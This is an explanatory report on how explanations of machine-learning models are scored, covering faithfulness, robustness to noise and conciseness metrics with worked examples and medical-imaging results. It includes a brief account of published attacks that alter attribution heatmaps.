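# Judging explanations of AI models by robustness to noise, conciseness and similarity to human explanations

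## Explanations of a model's decision and the problem of scoring them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that develops methods for showing why a model produced a particular output. A model is a function with numerical parameters that a training procedure has fitted to example data. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or one row of a table, and returns a prediction, usually a score for each of several possible labels. A large neural network has millions of parameters, and a person cannot learn from reading them why the network labeled a photograph "cat". An explanation method is a separate procedure that takes the model and the input and returns an account of that one prediction.

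*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction. The second example is a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but the explanation of one prediction consisted largely of words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

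Explanations also have a legal use. A creditor in the United States that turns down a loan application must send the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that both the regulation and the purpose of the law behind it require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant who stays in her job for two more years because of that explanation does not improve her chances with the model.

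### Feature attribution

Most research on scoring explanations concerns one type, the feature attribution. It gives each feature of the input (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) a number for its importance to the prediction. The explanation for a 784-pixel image is therefore 784 numbers, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap over the image. Some methods also give negative numbers to features that count against the predicted label.

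A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the attribution is easy to determine. Neural networks are not linear, and each method handles this differently.

- The gradient method of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot.
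- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts at a neutral input such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real one and accumulates the gradients along the way. The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.
- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches random parts of the input off, records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them, with the most weight on the samples closest to the original. The coefficients of the small model are the attribution.
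- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the grid is much coarser than the image. The result is a blurry heatmap of regions. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) contrasts it with pixel-level gradient maps, which tend to be noisy.

These methods can give different answers for the same prediction, even for a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no importance, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives x an importance of 1, the full change in output. Most people would prefer the Integrated Gradients result.

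Another, harder example from Sundararajan and colleagues uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the neutral input is 0 for both, so the output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to the first variable because it sets the minimum. A cost-sharing method from economics, which averages over every order of switching the variables on, attributes half to each. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

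### Why there is no answer key

Researchers test a classifier by running it on held-out examples whose correct labels they know and counting the errors. Testing an explanation method the same way would require the correct explanation for each prediction, which nobody has for neural networks. A person who recognizes a butterfly in a photograph still cannot say which pixels the network used to classify it, because that depends on the network's computation.

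Sundararajan and colleagues discuss an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the heatmap highlights pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. The network may have used the leaf as evidence, in which case the heatmap is right, or the attribution method may have assigned importance to pixels the network did not use. The heatmap alone cannot show which is true, and they report that every empirical test they could think of also failed to distinguish a flaw in the model from a flaw in the attribution method.

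In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call the general form of this problem the Challenge of Unverifiability. They describe scoring an explanation as a process with three steps. A model turns an input into a prediction, an explanation method turns the model and its prediction into an explanation, and a metric turns the explanation into a score. Researchers can check the prediction against labels, but they have no labels for the explanation, so they cannot check it. The metric takes this unverified explanation as its input, so the score cannot be verified either.

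Recomputing a score can confirm the arithmetic, but not that a higher score means a better explanation. Confirming that would take a set of explanations already known to be good or bad. Hedström and colleagues conclude that a metric's validity cannot be established but its consistency can, and they built MetaQuantus to test metrics for it.

They also hold that perfect knowledge of the model would yield true explanation labels. The two-number minimum above makes that doubtful, at least for attributions, because we know everything about that function and there are still two defensible answers. Neural networks are hard to explain partly because we don't know what they compute, and partly because "how important was this feature?" has no single meaning until someone defines it.

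### Three ways to do without one

Hedström and colleagues sort the field's methods for scoring explanations into three groups. Some measure whether explanations have desirable properties, some use synthetic tasks where researchers know in advance which features should matter, and others compare explanations with what a person would expect.

Synthetic tasks come closest to providing a known correct explanation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Yang and Kim, who pasted objects from one image collection onto backgrounds from another and trained networks to name either the object or the background. Since Yang and Kim knew where they had pasted the object, they knew roughly where the attribution should fall. However, the test runs only on that specially made dataset, so it cannot score explanations of, say, a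 bank's own loan model. The labels also record what the designers meant the network to learn, and a network can get the right answer in a different way. Hedström and colleagues warn that such labels may then misdescribe its decision process.

Comparing an explanation with a human prior is easy and intuitive. A common method checks how much of the attribution lies inside an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. But the model may have had good reasons to use what lies outside. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) gives an example from handwritten digits. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the empty space on the left, where an 8 has strokes, and the paper's explanations gave some of those blank pixels high importance. Inverting the important blank pixels quickly lowered the network's score for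 "3", so they did matter to the network. Scoring the explanations against an outline of the digit would have counted those pixels as errors. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder et al., 2015) concludes more generally that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and need not match human intuition.

The remaining option is to score explanations by their properties. Researchers can compute these for any model and dataset, without special training data and mostly without human labels, which is why the largest group of metrics is of this kind. The properties considered here are faithfulness, conciseness, robustness to noise (small changes to the input should not change the explanation much), and similarity to human explanations, which reintroduces the human prior as one score among several.

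### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on for a particular input. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that faithfulness matters because a user who works from a wrong account of the model's decision will draw wrong inferences and may act on them.

Faithfulness is also the standard for judging the other three criteria, which are robustness to noise, conciseness and similarity to human explanations. A method could ignore the model and name income, debt and payment history for every loan applicant. Its explanations would be short, would never change under noise, and would seem right to a loan officer, but they would carry no information about the model. Faithfulness metrics would detect this because they compare the attributions with how the model responds when its input changes.

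Researchers usually remove a feature and measure how far the output drops. A network with 784 inputs needs all 784 to run, so they replace the feature with a baseline value that stands for its absence. Sundararajan and colleagues use black for pixels and a zero vector for words. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out patches of the image. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) lists further options, including the average of the training data and replacement values from a generative model. The drop for a feature is the model's output on the original input minus its output with that feature at the baseline value.

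Two metrics built on this idea appear throughout the literature. One is Pixel-Flipping, which goes back to the digit experiments of Bach and colleagues.

1. Sort the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top pixel (or a small group, for large images) with the baseline value, run the model again and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
3. Leave that pixel replaced, go on to the next one in the order, and record the score again.
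4. Plot the score against the share of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.

If the attribution ranks the most important pixels first, the score falls steeply at the start and the area is small, so a lower value is better. In the digit images, nearly every pixel is black or white, so Bach and colleagues replaced a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which turns black into white and white into black. The score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest attributions and only slowly when they flipped those with attributions near zero.

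Samek and colleagues applied the method to colour photographs. In 5,040 images from each of three datasets, they replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, one at a time, up to 100 blocks or 15.7% of the image. They report the area over the curve, where larger is better. Of three heatmap methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, scored best on all three datasets. Gradient maps scored worst, and on one dataset their order of blocks was worse than a random order. The network was trained on a different dataset from that one, and Samek and colleagues suspect that gradients are particularly unreliable in such cases.

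Faithfulness Correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the sizes of the drops, rather than going through the attributions in ranked order.

1. Fix a subset size and draw a random subset S of that many features.
2. Add up the attributions of the features in S.
3. Set all the features in S to their baseline values together and record how far the output drops.
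4. Repeat for many random subsets, and compute the correlation between the sums from step 2 and the drops from step 3.

With a for the attributions, f for the model and x for the input, the formula is:

Faithfulness Correlation = corr over S of ( Σ a_i for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Subsets matter because features can substitute for one another. If a model's output is the larger of two inputs and both are 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, and only removing both shows that the model depends on them. But there are too many subsets to try them all. A digit image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and far more larger subsets, so the metric is estimated from a sample. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the estimate inaccurate.

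Both metrics have a weakness because they remove pixels. A photograph with a hundred blocks of random noise in it does not look like any photograph in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may then fall only because the network has never processed such an image, even if the removed pixels were unimportant. Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels. A procedure called Remove And Retrain addresses it more thoroughly by training the network from scratch on the masked images, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. Gevaert and colleagues decline to use it for a reason that seems right: the retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image, so the test no longer concerns the model whose decision needed explaining.

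### A worked example

An invented model with four features illustrates the arithmetic. Setting features 1 to 4 to their baseline values, one at a time, lowers the output by 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0 respectively. Three explanations, A, B and C, each divide a total importance of 1 among the features. A person looking at the same input marks features 2 and 3 as the reason for the label.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Correlation with drops |
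|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output on removal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Explanation A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Explanation B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undefined |
| Explanation C | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Person's reason | | yes | yes | | |

The last column gives the Faithfulness Correlation with subsets of one feature. The drops and all three explanations have the same mean, 0.25. For A, subtracting 0.25 from every number, multiplying each attribution by the drop for the same feature and adding the products gives 0.32. Dividing by the spread of the two lists, the square root of 0.57 × 0.21, gives a correlation of 0.92. A scores high even though it exaggerates the first feature and leaves out the third, because its attributions are large where the drops are large. For C, the products add up to −0.04 and the correlation is about −0.22, because C puts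 nearly all its weight on the features that the person marked and almost none on the one that affects the model's output most.

For B, every attribution equals the mean, so the correlation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than zero. Anyone who averages this metric over many inputs has to decide whether to leave such cases out or count them as failures, and that choice affects the score of any method that often spreads importance evenly.

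Suppose the output starts at 1.00 and the drops add up, so that removing features 1 and 2 together lowers it by 0.90. The correlations then stay the same for subsets of two or three features. Pixel-Flipping gives somewhat different results. Removing features in A's order takes the output from 1.00 to 0.40, 0.10, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.25. No explanation of this model can do better, because Pixel-Flipping uses only the order of the attributions and does not penalize A for exaggerating feature 1. Features 3 and 4 are tied in A, and removing them in the opposite order raises the area to 0.275. C's area is between 0.45 and 0.65, depending on how its ties are broken. B's attributions are all tied, so its area can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

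Doubling all of A's numbers to 1.80, 0.20, 0 and 0 changes neither metric, although the number for feature 1 is then three times the real drop. It does change a third measure, infidelity, which is the squared difference between the drop the attributions imply and the actual drop, averaged over a chosen set of alterations. With one feature removed at a time, A scores 0.035, C about 0.11 and the doubled A about 0.37, where lower is better. Infidelity therefore ranks C above the doubled A, the reverse of their order under correlation.

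Such reversals also occur outside toy cases. Two common measures for text test an explanation by keeping only its words or by deleting them. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and these two measures can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They expect the setting to decide as much of this as it can. They examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing the reasons in its loan-denial letters, and found that the rules and purpose of the letters supported some of the procedure's choices but not others.

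## How robustness to noise is measured

Robustness metrics compare the explanations of nearly identical inputs, whereas faithfulness metrics score the explanation of a single input. According to Subhash and colleagues, users care about robustness because they tend to assume that an explanation for one input also holds for similar inputs, and they may make a wrong decision if it does not. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her application mainly because of her debt, and she starts paying it off. If the bank's explanation would have been "short job history" had her income been a few dollars higher, she had little reason to act on the explanation she received.

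In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues consider clinicians who use a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. The network may label two identical-looking scans malignant while their heatmaps highlight different regions. The clinician then cannot tell which region to sample.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives another reason, which applies to methods such as LIME. If LIME's linear model is completely different a short distance away, it approximates the network poorly even near the original input.

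### The largest change and the steepest change

In the formulas below, E(x) is the explanation of an input x, y is a nearby input, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. The distance between the explanations of x and y is ‖E(y) − E(x)‖.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest such distance within a radius r of the input:

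Max-sensitivity = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖E(y) − E(x)‖

A lower score is better, and 0 means the explanation is the same everywhere in the neighborhood. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this metric as one of the field's standards.

Researchers can't test every nearby input, so they test a sample. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random points around each input, changing no pixel by more than 0.1, computed the explanation at each point and recorded the largest distance from the original explanation. They averaged the results over 50 inputs. They first scaled every explanation to length 1, because otherwise a method could improve its score by dividing all its attributions by 1,000. On ImageNet photographs, gradients multiplied by the pixel values scored 1.16 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.93. These are large changes, since two explanations of length 1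 with no features in common are 1.41 apart.

The sampled score is a lower bound on the true maximum because it is the largest value from only 50 random draws. For a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels, those draws are unlikely to include anything close to the worst case.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

Local Lipschitz estimate = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖E(y) − E(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

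The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, a condition in calculus that limits how fast a function can change. Unlike max-sensitivity, the ratio distinguishes gradual changes from jumps. Suppose two methods' explanations both change by up to 0.5 within a radius of 0.1, so both have a max-sensitivity of 0.5. If one changes steadily with distance, its ratio is 5. If the other jumps by the full 0.5 within a distance of 0.001, its ratio is 500.

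However, the ratio can be infinite. For the function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is 1 just below x = 1 and 0 just above it. The inputs 0.999 and 1.001 are 0.002 apart and their gradient explanations differ by 1, so the ratio is 500. Moving the inputs closer together raises the ratio without limit, while max-sensitivity stays at 1. Many neural networks consist of straight pieces that meet at kinks like this one, and Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because sampling can estimate it more reliably for such networks. They also show that max-sensitivity is never more than r times the Lipschitz value.

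Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the worst neighbor instead of drawing points at random. They use Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new point based on the results so far. They run 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. (SHAP approximates the cost-sharing method from economics mentioned earlier.) Adding 0.1 to a feature makes no sense for categorical data, such as criminal records, so there they compare only real examples that lie close together.

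Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, were less robust than gradient-based ones. They blame the way LIME handles images, switching whole patches of pixels on and off. LIME's random sampling may explain some of the difference, because two runs on the same input can give different explanations, and dividing even a small difference by a tiny distance gives a large ratio. The smaller search budget cannot explain the result, because a shorter search tends to find smaller ratios, which would make these methods look more robust.

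### Averages, percentages and changes inside the model

A maximum depends on a single neighbor. If 49 of 50 neighbors have explanations 0.02 away from the original and one is 1.00 away, the maximum is 1.00 although the explanation is steady almost everywhere. Bhatt and colleagues therefore also compute the average:

Average sensitivity = average over y near x of D(E(x), E(y))

D is any measure of distance between explanations, and neighbors can have different weights. In the example, the average is about 0.04. Subhash and colleagues note that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average. The maximum of a sample, however, tends to be lower than the true maximum. The average better predicts the effect of ordinary noise, but someone worried about deliberate manipulation would miss the one bad neighbor by looking only at the average.

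Bhatt and colleagues count only neighbors that get the same output from the model. They take these neighbors from the training data, so no comparison uses an unrealistic input, but a rare case may have no close neighbors. On census records, Integrated Gradients had the lowest max-sensitivity of six methods, 0.019. On measurements of iris flowers, it had the second highest, 0.495, and plain gradients had the lowest. On hospital records, SHAP had the lowest, 0.006. These results do not support ranking gradient-based methods above SHAP in general, or the reverse.

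The scores also depend heavily on the settings. Bhatt and colleagues report that SHAP's max-sensitivity on the census records was 0.060 at radius 2 in one experiment and 0.68 at radius 1 in another. The true maximum cannot fall as the radius grows, because the larger neighborhood contains the smaller one, so the experiments must have differed in some other way. Robustness scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the metric has the same name.

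Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, measure percentage changes, because methods produce numbers on very different scales. Their relative input stability is:

Relative input stability = max over y of ‖(E(x) − E(y)) / E(x)‖ / ‖(x − y) / x‖

The formula divides by E(x) and x feature by feature, and counts only neighbors with the same predicted label as x. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. A small constant replaces the denominator if it comes too close to zero, but nothing prevents division by zero in the numerator when a feature's attribution is zero. This is a problem because many explanations give most features no importance.

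Any formula that compares only inputs and explanations also fails to account for the fact that a model may give two similar inputs the same label for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane and moved some of them slightly. All the moved points kept their predicted label, but for some of them, the values computed by the network's hidden units (its internal representation) were now close to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such a case.

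Relative representation stability therefore keeps the same numerator but uses the percentage change in the internal representation as the denominator. A large change in the explanation then raises the score much less if the network's internal processing also changed a lot. Computing this score requires access to the network's hidden layers. Relative output stability avoids that requirement by using the change in the model's raw output scores instead.

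To estimate the three metrics, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 test cases from each of three datasets (credit, bail and income records) and made 50 slightly altered copies of each case. They compared seven methods, including one that assigned importance at random, and found that none was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output metrics, by 12.7% on average.

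Representation stability is useful for testing whether an explanation method adds instability of its own. It is less useful for deciding what to show the loan applicant, because she cannot see the hidden units and will assume that two almost identical applications have the same explanation, even if the network processed them differently.

Some papers use the word "stability" differently. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls an explanation stable if the model's prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. This tests whether the selected features are enough to determine the prediction, which is closer to faithfulness than to robustness to noise.

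### The worked example under noise

We can score explanations A, B and C of the four-feature model for robustness. Suppose we add a small amount of noise, of length 0.1, to the input and rerun the method behind each explanation on the noisy input.

| | Before noise | After noise | Distance | Lipschitz ratio | Correlation with drops, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.90, 0, 0 | 1.13 | 11.3 | 0.92, 0.23 |
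| B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| C | 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.28 | 2.8 | −0.22, 0 |

For A, features 1 and 2 each change by 0.80, so the distance is √(0.80² + 0.80²), or 1.13. Dividing by 0.1 gives the ratio. With only one noisy copy, the distance is also the estimate of both max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. Scaling the explanations to length 1 first, as Yeh and colleagues do, changes the distances to 1.25, 0 and 0.41 but not their order.

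Relative input stability can't be calculated directly for A, because features 3 and 4 have zero attributions before and after the noise, which makes their percentage change zero divided by zero. If we count that as no change, the numerator of the formula is 8.05 for A and 0.63 for C. Nearly all of A's 8.05 comes from feature 2, whose attribution rose 800%, from 0.10 to 0.90. Feature 1's attribution fell by the same amount but adds little, because it started at 0.90. The metric thus gives a lot of weight to changes in features that the original explanation treated as minor.

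B has a perfect score on every metric, as does the method that names the same three reasons for every loan applicant. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation always has the lowest possible sensitivity, so a good robustness score on its own is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

A's bad score comes from instability in the explanation method if the noise left the drops at 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, as the last column assumes. In that case, the model relied on the same features as before, and A's correlation with the drops fell from 0.92 to 0.23 only because the explanation changed.

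Suppose instead that the noise had changed the drops to 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 and 0. The new version of A would then correlate with them at 0.99, and the old version at −0.17. The distance would still be 1.13, but a method that kept its explanation constant would have given the wrong answer.

### Sensitivity of the explanation and of the model

Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of an explanation from the sensitivity of the model. If small changes to the input change the model's output a lot, a faithful explanation may have to change a lot too. But an explanation can also change much more than the output does.

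Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two numbers, a and b, for which a small change in the input reverses the gradient explanation but barely changes the output. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the importance to a. Raising b to 12.1 changes the output to 16.1 and the gradient to (0, 1), which gives all the importance to b. The gradient at the starting point is also misleading about larger changes. It gives b no importance, but raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18.

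Explanations can also stay the same when they should change. Repetto and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others on medical images, which showed that an attacker can change a network's classification while the heatmap still looks the same. A metric that only rewards steady explanations would give that heatmap a good score. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only neighbors with the same predicted label, but the original Lipschitz formula has no such condition.

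Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that whether an explanation should be more robust than the model it explains depends on the explanation's purpose. They discuss an image classifier that uses both the object and bits of background noise, where the noise that matters differs from one image to the next. A developer debugging the classifier wants the explanation to include the noise, because it influenced the output. Someone who wants to learn about the object may prefer an explanation that includes only the features the model uses consistently, and such an explanation may have to be more robust than the model. This seems right, but the second kind of explanation leaves out part of what the model did, so it should not be used as the reason for one particular decision.

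Robustness can sometimes be increased without reducing faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging explanations over nearby inputs can improve both, under conditions that this report discusses with the other conflicts between the criteria.

### Changing an explanation on purpose

Adding random noise tests how an explanation responds to chance changes in the input, but an attacker can search for the change that alters the explanation most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou did this for heatmaps of image classifiers in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). Repetto and colleagues credit them as the first to show that a minor change to an image can greatly alter its heatmap.

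Subhash and colleagues describe the method as a repeated search for an image that looks the same as the original and keeps its predicted label, but whose heatmap is as different as possible. The search can pursue any of three goals:

- lower the total importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest
- raise the importance of a region that the attacker has chosen
- move the heatmap's center of mass as far as possible

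Researchers measure robustness by comparing the explanation's ranking of the pixels before and after adding noise to the image, or by counting how many of the top-ranked pixels stay at the top. Subhash and colleagues warn that in medicine, an altered scan could draw attention away from a malignant tumor without changing the diagnosis.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter its gradient heatmap. The original and changed photographs looked nearly identical, and the network's probability for "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heatmaps were very different.

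In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues went further and turned heatmaps into an arbitrary target picture. Their changes to the input were hardly visible, and they kept all the class probabilities approximately the same, not just the winning label. They also gave a reason why this is possible, for gradient-based methods:

1. Take all the inputs for which the network gives the same output. Together they form a surface in the space of possible inputs.
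2. At each point on the surface, the gradient is perpendicular to it.
3. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradient points in almost the same direction at neighboring points. If it is strongly curved, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays constant.

Their upper limit on how far an attacker can change the heatmap is proportional to the curvature of the surface and to the distance travelled along it. For example, moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular direction by about 0.6 degrees, while moving the same distance along a more sharply curved circle of radius 0.05 turns it by about 115 degrees.

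This makes it harder to say whether the model or the method is at fault. The curvature belongs to the network, and the gradient map is correct at both points. The map shows which pixels would affect the score if they changed slightly, and those pixels really do differ between the two images. But most users want to know which parts of the image led to the label. Testing whether those parts changed would require removing parts of both images and comparing the drops in score, as in the worked example.

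### Noise in medical images and tables

The attacks show what noise can do, but most noise in practice comes from scanners, file formats and errors in records. Repetto and colleagues measured robustness to both attacks and ordinary noise on three collections of medical images (skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays), using eight networks and ten explanation methods.

For the attack, they altered 100 images per method, in up to 100 steps each, to lower the importance of the top-ranked pixels without changing the prediction. No pixel's value could change by more than 2/255 of its range, or less than 1%. For natural noise, they altered every test image by reducing its contrast, applying JPEG compression or adding speckle noise, a grainy disturbance from the sensor.

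They compared the heatmaps before and after in three ways. The first is the distance used in the formulas above. The second is structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. The third, which they introduce, averages each heatmap over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels before comparing how the importance is distributed, so a shift to a neighboring pixel has little effect on the result. The second and third measures both equal 1 for identical heatmaps.

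The table gives their results on skin lesions for one network, ResNet50, which classified 91% of the unaltered images correctly. Grad-CAM++ is a later version of Grad-CAM.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++: regional agreement | Grad-CAM++: SSIM | Grad-CAM++: distance | SmoothGrad: regional agreement | SmoothGrad: SSIM | SmoothGrad: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.28 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.54 |
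| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.88 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.59 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.33 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.60 |
| Attack | 91% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.05 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.49 |

Which method is more robust can depend on the metric. Under JPEG compression and speckle noise, Grad-CAM++ does better on regional agreement and SSIM, while SmoothGrad does better on distance. Distance also grows with the overall size of the numbers in a heatmap, so a difference in scale between the methods may explain part of the distance result. Under attack, SmoothGrad does better on all three metrics. Repetto and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on whether exact pixels or general regions matter for the application. For a biopsy, the region seems more important.

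The results for JPEG compression and speckle noise are harder to interpret because accuracy dropped. The network must have changed its prediction on many images, and an explanation of a different label should look different. The averages cover all test images, so they mix justified changes in the explanations with unjustified ones. Lower contrast is a cleaner test because accuracy hardly changed, and Grad-CAM++ was quite robust to it on this network. It was not robust on another network, ConvNeXt, where its SSIM was only 0.58 even though accuracy was 93% with and without the change in contrast.

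SmoothGrad's scores are almost the same in all four rows, although the changes to the image are very different. They also barely vary on ConvNeXt, where the SSIM is always 0.81 or 0.82. This is probably because SmoothGrad adds random noise of its own, so two runs on the same image would already differ by about this much. If so, we can learn little from the scores about how SmoothGrad responds to JPEG compression or to the attack. Running it twice on an unaltered image would test this, and the same check would be useful for LIME.

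Newer transformer networks show a similar split. Repetto and colleagues used ViT, a transformer, on skin lesions to compare AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, with the gradient-based LibraGrad. AttnLRP did better under attack on all three measures. Under JPEG compression, LibraGrad scored higher on regional agreement (0.79 to 0.59), but AttnLRP scored higher on SSIM (0.76 to 0.42).

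There is less evidence on realistic noise in tables. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study in which Pawlicki shuffled values at random, replaced some with the median or added Gaussian noise, and examined how SHAP explanations changed. Shuffling had the largest effect, and the size of the effect differed between datasets. But shuffling can replace a value with a very different one, so the basis for the model's prediction may have changed too. A fair comparison would need to match the three kinds of noise in size and check whether the predictions changed.

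## How conciseness is measured

Conciseness metrics estimate how much effort an explanation takes to understand. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the reader's cognitive effort rather than the explanation's size, but the formulas they collected all measure size in some way. A program can count features quickly, but measuring effort directly requires an experiment with people.

The right length depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues compare two readers. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a short list of features. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may accept a long list, because she can weed out irrelevant features but cannot recover one that the explanation left out. Iser (2024) writes in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* that people tend to prefer shorter explanations and ones that apply to many situations.

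### Formulas for attributions

The simplest metric is the number of features with a non-zero attribution. In the four-feature example, explanation A has 2 and explanations B and C each have 4. But an attribution of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.90, and many methods give almost every feature at least a tiny attribution.

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead, which measures how evenly the importance is spread. They ignore the signs of the attributions and divide the size of each one by the total, so that each feature has a share p_i and the shares add up to 1. Then:

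Entropy = − Σ p_i ln p_i

Features with a share of zero add nothing to the entropy. For A, the entropy is −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.10 ln 0.10), or 0.33. Entropy ranges from 0, when one feature has all the importance, to the logarithm of the number of features, when they all have the same share. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. This number is 1.4 for A, 2.8 for C and 4 for B.

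Researchers also apply entropy to language models, where the features are tokens (words or pieces of words). *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) argues that an explanation cut down to its top few tokens should also give those tokens clearly different scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same measure.

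The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is another measure of how unevenly the importance is spread. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the sizes of the attributions. With the d shares sorted from smallest to largest, and p_(k) the k-th in that order:

Gini index = 1 − 2 Σ p_(k) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

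A higher index means a more concise explanation. For A, the two zeros add nothing to the sum, which is 0.10 × 0.375 + 0.90 × 0.125 = 0.15, so the index is 0.70. The index is 0 if all features have equal shares. Chalasani and colleagues give 1 as the score of an explanation with a single non-zero feature, but their formula gives 1 − 1/d for d features. This maximum is 0.999 for an image of 784 pixels but only 0.75 for four features.

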